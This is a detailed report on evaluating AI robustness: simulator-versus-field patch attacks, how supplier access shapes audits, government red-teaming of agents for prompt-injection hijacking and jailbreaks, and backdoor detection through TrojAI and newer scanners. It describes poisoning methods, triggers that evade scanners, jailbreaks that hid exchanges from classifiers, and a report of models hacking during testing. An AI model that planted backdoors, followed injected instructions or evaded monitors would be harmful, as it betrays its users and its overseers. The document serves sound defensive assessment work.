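Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *CARLA-GEAR*, built a tool that generates simulated pictures for comparing defences more systematically. It covers four tasks: labelling every pixel, finding objects in flat pictures, finding them in three dimensions, and estimating distance. The published data has ten situations, nine with patches on roadside billboards and one with a patch on the back of a truck. Each situation has 100 pictures for designing the patch, 50 for checking it, and test sets of 50 that show the same scenes with a hostile patch, a random patch or no patch. Generating 50 pictures takes about eight minutes, and designing the patches takes most of the computation.

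Three methods of detecting patches did well in most situations, but all three did poorly in two of the billboard scenes and the truck scene. A developer who had tested in only one street could easily have missed this. In scenes where the patch did little harm, defences that masked it sometimes made the model less accurate.

Nesti and colleagues did not test night, fog or heavy rain, and none of their attacks took account of the defence. They acknowledge that CARLA's images differ clearly from real photographs, and they adjusted three of the models to those images to improve performance before testing them. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025), which tests attacks live in CARLA instead of on stored images, went further and trained its detectors on CARLA data first. Such changes keep the simulator's appearance from distorting the scores,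 but the model tested is no longer the one that would be used on the road.

Defences developed entirely in a simulator have a similar problem. *AD²* (2026) used one simulated route to train a detector for attacks on a car's cameras, and another to test it. The second route shows whether the detector works on new scenes, but not whether it works with a real camera.

### Measuring the gap with paired radar images

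To measure the gap between simulated and real data directly, researchers need both kinds of data for the same object. The US Air Force's SAMPLE collection provides this for radar, where real data is particularly expensive because the radar has to be flown on an aircraft. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how researchers paired real images of military vehicles, from a collection more than 20 years old, with images simulated from computer models of the same vehicles. They used old photographs to position the models' doors, hatches and equipment correctly, because such details matter when the radar's wavelength is only about 3 cm. However, the simulated ground is flat and empty, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt.

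The public part of SAMPLE has 1,345 pairs covering ten types of vehicle, according to *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024). *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) lists 806 training pairs, with the radar looking down at 14 to 16 degrees, and 539 test pairs at 17 degrees. The radar's compass angle around each vehicle varies only from 10 to 80 degrees, as *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes, less than a fifth of a full circle.

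Researchers can use the pairs to train one model on measured images and another on simulated ones, then test both on measured images:

gap = accuracy after measured training − accuracy after simulated training

The SAMPLE paper reported that a network trained on measured images was almost perfect, while one trained only on simulated images did much worse. Since the vehicles, angles and hatches matched closely, the cause had to be subtler differences, such as the ground or how the simulator computes echoes.

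The gap would probably be wider in practice. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* notes that an operator is unlikely to have such detailed information about the vehicles. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) adds that SAMPLE's makers shifted the measured images to line each vehicle up with its simulated counterpart. To do that, an operator would need to know the vehicle's identity, which the system is supposed to work out.

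SAMPLE also measures ordinary recognition, and a simulator good enough for that may still give wrong results for attacks. To test an attack, an assessor needs four recordings: the real scene and the simulated scene, each with and without the hostile element.

### When attacks leave the computer

Several recent studies have compared digital and physical versions of the same attack. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured two object-detection models' average confidence in their detections. Patches pasted into image files lowered it from 0.96 to 0.55 for one model and from 0.98 to 0.77 for the other. Printed patches lowered it only to 0.88 and 0.93, about a fifth of the digital effect for the first model and about a quarter for the second. RAND's drone trial showed a similar loss.

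The ranking of attacks can change outdoors, so assessors may not be able to correct digital results by reducing them all by the same proportion. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compared patches on and around a vehicle seen from above. Patches around the vehicle worked best digitally, but a patch on the roof worked best outdoors, where it was more consistently visible to the camera.

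The ranking of defences can also change between digital and physical tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences digitally and then on 540 frames filmed with a phone. Those that did well digitally generally did well on the phone footage, but PAD, which had been strong in the digital tests, fell behind many others. It found the patches but often mistook people for patches too, which led the detector to make errors. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2025), in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness*, ran trials at sea because earlier work had shown that attacks and defences often behave differently outside the laboratory. They also report notable disparities between laboratory and field results.

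Most of these comparisons used pasted patches, which are a crude kind of simulation. A better method starts from a real place. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, photographed seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and an envelope, from many positions and built a three-dimensional computer model of each scene. They added a hostile patch to the model, stuck a printed copy of the same patch on the real object, and compared real and computed pictures from matching positions. They also tried the usual shortcut of bending a flat patch to suit the viewing angle and pasting it in. The table gives some of the attack success rates:

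| Camera position | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, nearly face-on | 62.6% | 50.0% | 58.6% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more to the side | 0.2% | 59.9% | 0.0% |
| 1 to 3 m, 45° or more to the side | 66.9% | 55.6% | 61.6% |
| 3 m or more, nearly face-on | 24.7% | 13.9% | 42.2% |
| All positions | 45.3% | 51.7% | 46.0% |

Averaged over all positions, the reconstruction came within one percentage point of reality, but only because overestimates in some positions cancelled underestimates in others. Across the eight individual combinations of distance and angle, its average error was about 6 points, compared with about 19 for the pasted patch. The reconstruction still greatly exaggerated the danger at three metres or more, and many real cameras work from much farther away. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the reconstruction matter more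 when the object covers fewer pixels, and they relied mainly on nearer views in their later experiments.

Video generators and "world models", which learn to predict how a scene will look as time passes or the camera moves, could make varied test scenes even cheaper to produce. But a generated scene can look right to a person and still give misleading test results. Yuan and Zhang warn that even visually plausible edits to a scene can change how a model responds to a patch, since small differences in colour or alignment may be enough. Anyone who tests attacks on generated video should therefore check it against real footage of the same attack.

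### False alarms and missed attacks

The pasted patch overstated the real patch's success in some conditions and understated it in others. From close up and far to one side, it succeeded about 60% of the time, while the real patch almost never worked, because pasting kept the pattern visible at an angle where a real camera would barely see it. From three metres or more, nearly face-on, the pasted patch succeeded 14% of the time and the real one 25%.

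False alarms are especially likely when someone designs an attack inside the simulator. The design software keeps any modification that alters the model's answer, including those that work only because of a flaw in the simulated lighting or camera. An attack can also fail in simulation only because the simulator leaves something out, such as glare from wet paint that a pattern might depend on.

Assessors are more likely to catch false alarms than missed attacks because they tend to field-test only the attacks that worked in simulation. Suppose 20 out of 100 attacks work in simulation, and 8 of those also work in the field. If 5% of the other 80 would work in the field too, assessors would miss 4 of the 12 attacks that work there. To find such attacks, assessors should also field-test a random sample of the ones that failed in simulation.

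### Comparing the rankings

The best way to judge whether a simulator is good enough is to run the same attacks and defences in simulation and in the field, rank them in each, and report how well the rankings agree. With n defences there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so six defences make 15 pairs. If the same defence ranks higher in both settings for 12 of the 15 pairs, the agreement is 80%, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

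The simulator's developers should publish their predictions before the field test, so that they cannot adjust the simulator to fit the results. They should also report agreement separately for each distance, angle and type of weather, since the average can be good even when some conditions produce large errors. SABER's field exercises would allow this comparison if DARPA simulated the same attacks and released both sets of results.

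A simulator can rank defences correctly and still be wrong about how often attacks succeed. A developer choosing between two defences may need only the ranking, but a commander deciding whether to send out a drone also needs the success rate. A simulator that matches field results for one camera and model may not match them for another, so assessors should repeat some field tests when either changes.

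## Whether a system can be assessed without its supplier's help

An assessor can test a system only as far as their access allows, and that access often depends on the company that built it. Bastian notes that some suppliers cooperate and others do not, and that this affects the assessment, but does not explain how.

Whether a supplier cooperates is separate from how much access an assessor has to its system. The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM language models, so an assessor can examine them without contacting the company. The vendor of a closed service might lift its query limits and lend the assessor an engineer but still keep its weights secret.

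### What each level of access allows

The table describes the assessor's access, which may be greater or less than an attacker's. It puts prompt injection beside evasion, the most similar of the older categories.

| What the assessor has | Evasion and prompt injection | Poisoning and backdoors | Extraction and inversion | What the assessor cannot conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole system, its training data and the supplier's staff | Design attacks using the weights; test the model and its filters separately | Inspect the data, trace its sources and search the model | Compare errors on training records with errors on similar unused records | That no attack exists, or that real attackers could do the same |
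| Weights without training history | Design attacks using the weights, but not test the supplier's own filters | Search the model without knowing what went into it | Try to recover training data, with no records to check the result against | That the training data was clean, or that the supplier's hosted version behaves the same way |
| A query interface only | Try inputs by hand, by automated search or from a proxy model | Look for changed answers after each update | Train a copy and measure how often it agrees with the original | That no hidden trigger exists, or that the system would withstand someone who stole its weights |
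| No access before purchase | Test a proxy model only | Read what the supplier has published | None | How well this product resists any attack |

Having a model's weights can make an assessment seem more complete than it is. Smith and Ingram advise organisations to check the digital signature of a downloaded model and to run the model first on an isolated computer. A signature shows that the file is the one the supplier released, but a supplier can also sign a poisoned model. Searching the model for backdoors is difficult, as the next section explains.

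The assessor also has to test the version of the model that the buyer will run. Developers often compress a model by rounding its weights to fewer digits, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the rounding itself triggers the hidden behaviour, so an assessor who tested only the full-precision model would miss it.

### The case that outside access is too little

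*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone cannot support a thorough assessment. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone could try, so assessors must guess which ones matter. Suppose a backdoor responds to one sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are a trillion (10,000³) possible sequences, so an assessor who tried a million of them would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding the trigger.

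If a system handles 300 randomly chosen inputs correctly, its error rate on inputs of that kind is probably below 1%. This does not show how often it would fail against an attacker, who does not choose inputs at random.

An outsider who can only send queries to a system cannot test its parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter, which matters to a buyer who plans to use the same model without the filter. A supplier that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

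An assessor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input will do the most damage, while an outsider has to search by trial and error. The assessor can also alter the numbers that pass between the model's layers, which sometimes exposes a fault before anyone has found an input that triggers it. Some faults found this way may have no such input, so they need checking. The assessor can also test how the model responds to further training. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. This matters to a buyer if the weights might leak or the supplier lets customers train the model further.

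Even the weights do not reveal where the training data came from. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box access" for access to documents, code, training data and the results of the supplier's own tests. Bastian's three access levels leave this out because they describe what an attacker can see of the model. Such access may be the most valuable help a supplier can give an assessor, particularly in looking for poisoned data.

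The paper reviews methods and includes no experiment comparing assessors with different access to the same system. Some of its evidence also suggests that outsiders can find effective attacks. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were designed on open-weight models and then tried on the closed ones. Prompts written by people, which require no access to weights, are among the best attacks on language models. Inside knowledge also made little difference in RAND's small image test. The case for deep access is therefore much stronger for backdoors and poisoned data than for evasion and prompt injection.

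### The suppliers' case

Suppliers have good reasons to be careful with their models' weights, which are trade secrets and would give anyone who stole them permanent white-box access. An assessment that leaked the weights could do more harm than the weaknesses it was meant to find.

Black-box testing avoids most of this risk. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this kind of testing, and that its results reflect how a system behaves in practice. Google went further in 2021, when it was lobbying the European Union over its AI law. It said there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

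Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to limit leaks. A supplier could let assessors run their tests remotely on the real model without being able to copy it. Assessors could first develop the tests on a mock version, or they could work at the supplier's offices, as international nuclear inspectors do at the sites they visit. Confidentiality agreements and rules on conflicts of interest already allow financial auditors to see sensitive records. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a bigger risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

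Designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure is still a research problem, because some of the internal values an assessor might request could be used to reconstruct the weights. On-site work is expensive, and a small company that makes gate cameras may have no engineer to spare.

Deep access can also create dangers during the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models internet access and turned off their cyber safety classifiers for one set of tests. The researchers were not sure when an agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. An assessor who asks a supplier to remove a system's protections needs to be able to contain that system.

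The suppliers' best argument against giving assessors inside access is that real attackers often have only a query interface. A weakness that assessors can find only with the weights, the filter's design and an engineer's advice may never affect a customer. But assessors have less time than attackers, and inside knowledge helps make up for that. A fair report would list every weakness with the access needed to exploit it, which may be less than the assessor used to find it.

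### What assessors found with suppliers' help

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). The institute, part of NIST, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Early access helped CAISI understand how the product was built, and it later attacked the released version. It found two software flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of the product's other protections. When CAISI combined them with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, an attacker could have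 taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, while Cline took 39 days to act on the report about its coding tool. The case also supports testing whole systems, since an assessor who looked only at the software or only at the model might have dismissed the problem.

In work that began in May 2025, UK AISI had deeper access to OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It received unreleased prototypes, models with some protections removed, internal policy documents and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also turned off individual safeguards so the team could test the others separately. UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of these led to changes in the product, changes in how OpenAI enforces its rules, or further training of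 its classifiers.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports similar work on classifiers that detect jailbreaks. Both institutes received early versions of the classifiers, unprotected models, documents on known weaknesses, and the scores the classifiers gave to each attempt. Anthropic patched several prompt injection weaknesses. It restructured the whole safeguard system after a jailbreak hid harmful exchanges from the classifiers, because a patch would have stopped only that attack.

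These are good results, but both accounts come from the suppliers, which published them on the same day. Neither gives the number of weaknesses that remained. Most of the work concerned users who try to misuse a model, and only the ChatGPT Agent test clearly concerned an outsider who attacks a user. OpenAI says its help let UK AISI find failures that would be much harder for real attackers to find. This supports both the claim that access helps and the suppliers' claim that access exaggerates the danger. Neither company reports having a second team attack the same safeguards without special access, so nobody can say how many of the findings depended on that access.

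### Testing Chinese models without their developers

CAISI does not need permission to test an open-weight model. It downloads the weights and runs them on servers it controls.

In September 2025, NIST's CAISI published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on the most secure of the three were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that in one hijacking task, DeepSeek's R1 tried to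 send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models.

CAISI, the assessor, had interests of its own. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and NIST's announcement quoted the commerce secretary saying the report showed "American AI dominates". This does not make the figures wrong, and others can run their own tests because the weights are open. But some of the benchmarks were private, so outsiders cannot repeat all of CAISI's work exactly.

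A newer Chinese model did much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a simulated office in which an agent handled emails, calendar entries and documents, any of which might contain an attacker's instructions. CAISI started with 31 published attacks and used whichever had worked best against each model in an earlier trial. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

CAISI then used an automated system to develop attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed US models. This test covered only one attacker's task and one route into the system. Still, it shows why a perfect score against published attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who keeps trying. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made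 over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 leading models, and every model failed at least once. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. An assessor with no access to a product could therefore learn more from a robust proxy than from a weak one.

When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with its American rivals, it tested the US models with their companies' system-level protections switched on, as customers would get them, and the Chinese models with no added protections. That is realistic for a buyer who downloads the weights and adds nothing, but it does not show how much of the difference lies in the models themselves. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted service and acknowledges that it might give different results.

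Working without the developer takes extra effort, because a poor score could simply mean that the assessor set up the model badly. To check its setup, CAISI first reproduced some of Z.ai's published benchmark results, and it did the same for DeepSeek V4. An independent assessor can also check the developer's claims. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a private programming test that Z.ai could not have prepared for, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

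An assessor learns less when the weights are not yet available. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the model and four days before the deadline for publishing its weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. They measured how well Kimi K3 could carry out attacks but gave no figures on how easily someone could hijack it, which a company planning to build an agent on it would need to know.

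#### What the weights do not reveal

Outsiders can find suspicious behaviour if they know what to compare. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder was 19% more likely to produce hackable code when told it was writing for a US defence contractor. Anyone can run a test like this by changing only the customer's name in the request. But the result alone cannot show whether somebody planted the behaviour or the model picked it up by accident from its training data. Finding out would take the training records and the developer's cooperation.

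A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. It also says American companies already use these models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. A buyer who does not know that a product contains a particular model cannot have that model tested.

Weaknesses also have to be fixed after they are found. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT Agent for every user at once. *Security Stress Test*, a study of DeepSeek-V4-Pro by the research group FAR.AI, points out that nobody can patch already downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The developer can release a better version, but each user has to install it. Until then, users have to add filters or restrict what the model can do.

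### What makes suppliers cooperate

A buyer has the most influence before signing the contract. A Pentagon programme manager, for instance, can give testers only the training data and specifications that the supplier has agreed to provide. The port in the earlier example could ask its image-recognition vendor for:

- a trial account before purchase, with written permission to attack it
- the sources of the training data, or a chance to inspect them at the vendor's offices
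- notice of every model update, and time to repeat the tests before it goes live
- a deadline for fixing serious weaknesses

A single port may be too small a customer to get all this. Several ports could share one assessment, which would also spare the vendor from answering the same questions repeatedly.

Researchers who are not customers need legal protection. OpenAI says its monitoring would probably flag anyone who tried to develop the kind of attack UK AISI was looking for, and that it would eventually ban the account. It turned off these bans for UK AISI. An independent researcher who ran the same tests would probably lose the account, and might also break the terms of service or a computer crime law. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not stop a company from suing. A supplier can remove much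 of the risk by promising not to sue or ban researchers who follow published rules.

Governments can also require cooperation, though the United States has mostly moved away from this. President Biden's 2023 order required AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and President Trump cancelled it on his first day back in office, according to CGTN (2026). A 2026 Trump order set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that companies join voluntarily. Assessors who rely on voluntary access may hesitate to publish harsh findings if the supplier can end the arrangement.

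The newest commitments are voluntary too. In early December 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by that date. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

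The published deadlines do not specify what the auditors will be allowed to see. A company could meet the commitment by giving an auditor only a query interface or by giving it access to weights, data and staff, but the resulting reports would support very different conclusions. The controls may also have little to do with counter-AI. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, they are meant to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". A company could make good progress on that without testing whether a stranger's email can hijack its agent.

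Each company will also hire its own auditor. Companies in the United States hire their own financial auditors too, but Casper and colleagues point out that those auditors have to follow common standards and legal rules on independence. AI auditors had no widely adopted standards when their paper appeared in 2024. Buyers who want to rely on the new audits should ask who chose the tests, what access the auditor had and whether the auditor could publish without the company's approval.

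### Comparing access levels on one system

An experiment could settle much of this dispute. Several teams of similar skill would assess the same version of the same system, with equal time and money but different access. The teams would have to be separate because people who have seen a system's design cannot forget it before a black-box test. The organisers could also plant a few weaknesses, including a backdoor, to see what every team missed.

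Suppose the teams with full access find 20 weaknesses, 12 of which can be exploited through the public interface. The teams with only that interface find 9 of the 12. They have found 75% of the known weaknesses that an ordinary attacker could use, but only 45% of the total. A supplier would stress the 75%, while a buyer worried about insiders or stolen weights would care more about the 45%. If the 75% were instead close to 100% for many systems, query access would be enough for most commercial purchases. If it were 30%, buyers would have a strong reason to insist on more access.

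DARPA will collect some of this evidence when it varies the red team's access in the SABER exercises. However, the same red team will run every exercise, so what it learns at one level of access may help it at the next. SABER leaves out language models. CAISI and UK AISI could provide the evidence on those in their work with OpenAI and Anthropic, by giving a second team only ordinary customer accounts.

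## Whether sabotage can be found in a finished model

A buyer who has a model's weights can search them for a backdoor, which ordinary tests rarely reveal because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

The largest public effort to find out whether looking for sabotage in a finished model can work was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), says it concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and see little or nothing of the training data. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for methods of recovering triggers, notes that the attacker may also have deleted the poisoned data.

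### How little poison it takes

Even a developer who has all the training data would struggle to find the poison in it. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a project involving Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights) on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). About 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison models of every size, even though their share of the largest data set was roughly 40 times smaller than their share of the smallest.

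If 250 poisoned documents are scattered among 100 million, an inspector who reads 100,000 at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one, and would still have to recognise it as poisoned.

*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern in agents. The absolute number of poisoned examples determined whether a model learned to make a hidden tool call that sent data out. The trigger was a system date in 2026, so someone who tested the agent with a 2025 date would have seen nothing wrong.

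### How TrojAI tested detectors

NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors. In an early round, a small coloured shape on a traffic sign might make a backdoored model misread the sign. For each round, NIST gave research teams a set of labelled models to practise on and kept the test models hidden, so the teams could not examine them by hand. The teams submitted detection software, and NIST ran it on the test models on a machine with no internet connection. Most rounds also had a third set of models for checking whether a team had tuned its software to the test set through repeated submissions.

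The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors, and then large language models in 2024. NIST also reduced the number of practice models, from 1,000 in the first round to 12 in the first language-model round, to encourage methods that would work on unfamiliar models.

Each detector scored every model on how likely it was to contain a backdoor. The programme came to rank detectors by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sabotaged model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector gets 1.0, and guessing gets 0.5. Suppose three sabotaged models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The sabotaged model scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

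ROC-AUC measures only how well a detector ranks models. A buyer with a single model also needs to know what score is high enough to reject it.

### Looking for marks in the weights

Defenders can look for a backdoor by checking for the marks it leaves in the weights. Suppose a trigger makes a model label any picture "speed limit". The model has to give that answer for pictures of every kind when the trigger is present, so the weights leading to that label in the final layer often add up to an unusually large total, which a simple statistical test can detect. Most teams calculated many statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average, the spread and the largest value, then trained a second model on the labelled practice set to tell sabotaged models from clean ones.

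Inspecting a model's weights is quick because the analyst doesn't have to run the model. In each of several rounds, one team's software checked all the models in roughly ten minutes. The method works especially well if the suspect model is an altered copy of a public one, since the analyst can subtract the original weights and study only the changes.

Models trained from scratch are harder to compare because neurons that have the same function can end up in different positions. Sorting the weights by size avoids this problem, and it raised the ROC-AUC from 0.44 to 0.90 on one set of traffic-sign models. But sorting also discards useful information about position. On another set, where the models generally started from the same public weights, it lowered the ROC-AUC from 0.98 to 0.81.

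Weight analysis becomes less reliable as models grow, because a backdoor in a large model can be spread over many tiny changes. It also requires many labelled models similar to the one being tested. A positive result gives only a probability that the model has a backdoor, and does not show what the trigger is.

### Reconstructing the trigger

The other main method works backwards from the model's behaviour. For each label, the analyst searches for the smallest pattern that, when added to a set of ordinary pictures, makes the model wrongly give them all that label. A large enough pattern can force almost any label, but a planted trigger is usually small. If one label can be forced with a much smaller pattern than the rest, the model is suspect, and the analyst has a pattern to test.

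The search can be slow. In one object-detection round, teams had ten minutes per model, while existing scanners took an average of 50 hours. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising candidates early.

Text is harder to search than pictures because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. For language models, the same team looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model reply "Click this link for more information". Training links those words so strongly that the model tends to complete the sentence after seeing the first few, even without the trigger. The team's software tries each token in the vocabulary as a starting point and looks for a continuation that stays unusually likely across many unrelated prompts.

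This works best when the response is always the same, but a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code produces different text each time. The trigger may not be a fixed phrase either. Reese and colleagues describe backdoors triggered by a whole topic, such as computer science.

Neither method did better in every round, as these ROC-AUC scores show:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
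|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Weight analysis did much worse in the February 2023 object-detection round than in the August 2022 round because the later round mixed several model designs and data sets. The August round used two designs and one data set, so the hidden models closely resembled the practice ones.

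### A perfect score on 12 models

In the first language-model round, in April 2024, four teams scored a perfect 1.0, but there were only 12 hidden models. If six of them were sabotaged, a detector that catches 80% of sabotaged models would catch all six about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

The backdoors were also fairly easy to recognise. Each had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and NIST used a sabotaged model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Testers later ran the four winning detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

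An unreliable trigger may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying. A trigger that works 20% of the time has an 89% chance of working at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰). But unreliable backdoors are not always harder to find. In a 2023 round on models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05 when testers switched to less reliable backdoors.

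Another TrojAI experiment used linear probes, simple formulas that classify the numbers passing between a model's layers. Testers examined 40 language models, trained a probe at every layer for each backdoor, and kept the best result. The average ROC-AUC was 0.935. The probes flagged inputs that activated a backdoor, not models that contained one, so this score cannot be compared with the detectors' scores. The testers trained the probes on labelled examples of known triggers, which a buyer would not have.

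The probes' scores depended heavily on how the backdoor was planted. They averaged 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports scores of 0.987 to 0.992 for spotting triggered inputs to a model with 8 billion parameters, but again with a simple trigger. Methods that read a model's internal activity did worse on more complex triggers. These methods may be more useful for monitoring a model in operation than for inspecting one before purchase.

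### Triggers that nobody planted

A detector can also find a trigger that arose by accident. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that identifies sites in aerial photographs. In its training pictures, schools often have a football pitch nearby and military bases rarely do, so the model learns to treat a pitch as strong evidence of a school. An enemy who discovered this could build a pitch on a base to change the model's answer, as a planted trigger would.

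The programme called these accidental weaknesses "natural trojans", and they caused some of the false alarms that persisted throughout its work. To see how strong natural trojans could be, testers designed patches to fool traffic-sign models, using the same size and position as the planted triggers. Some patches reproduced a trigger already planted in a sabotaged model. None of the others worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. That difference helps to distinguish natural trojans from planted ones, but it would shrink if an attacker settled for an unreliable trigger.

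Hardening a model may make false alarms more likely. In some rounds, the clean models that detectors misjudged most often tended to have had more adversarial training. The testers did not establish that the training caused the errors.

A buyer might reject a model with a serious natural trojan anyway, since an adversary can exploit it without having planted it. But a positive test result is not enough to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

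### Detectors that fitted the test too closely

A detector trained on NIST's models may learn quirks of how NIST made them. To check, testers took the detectors from three rounds of image classification and ran them on models from the other rounds. One team's detectors did well on the December 2020 models they were built for but poorly on models from the rounds before and after, even though the basic task was the same. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round.

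Detectors were also very sensitive to training settings, such as the number of passes through the training data. A commercial supplier's settings are unlikely to match NIST's, so a detector will probably do worse for a buyer than it did on the leaderboard. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the benefit of combining detectors varied on the models held back for the final check.

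### Newer scanners and attackers who know about them

Since the programme ended, researchers have built scanners that need less preparation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that requires no knowledge of the trigger or the planted response. In tests on language models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of the 41 models with fixed-response backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of the six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code.

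A test on 13 clean models is too small to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. If 1% of the models on the market were sabotaged, that scanner would flag more than 20 clean models for every sabotaged one it caught.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (November 2026) reports a method that analyzes a model's weights without running the model. It correctly identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. When the researchers used their knowledge of the method to design an attack that would evade it, it succeeded in 0 of 16 cases. The backdoors still worked every time in the eight models for which the researchers reported this. Traces of the trigger remained in the weights of some of these models, so a better method might find them,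 but the attacker could then adapt again.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor that no efficient program can detect, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

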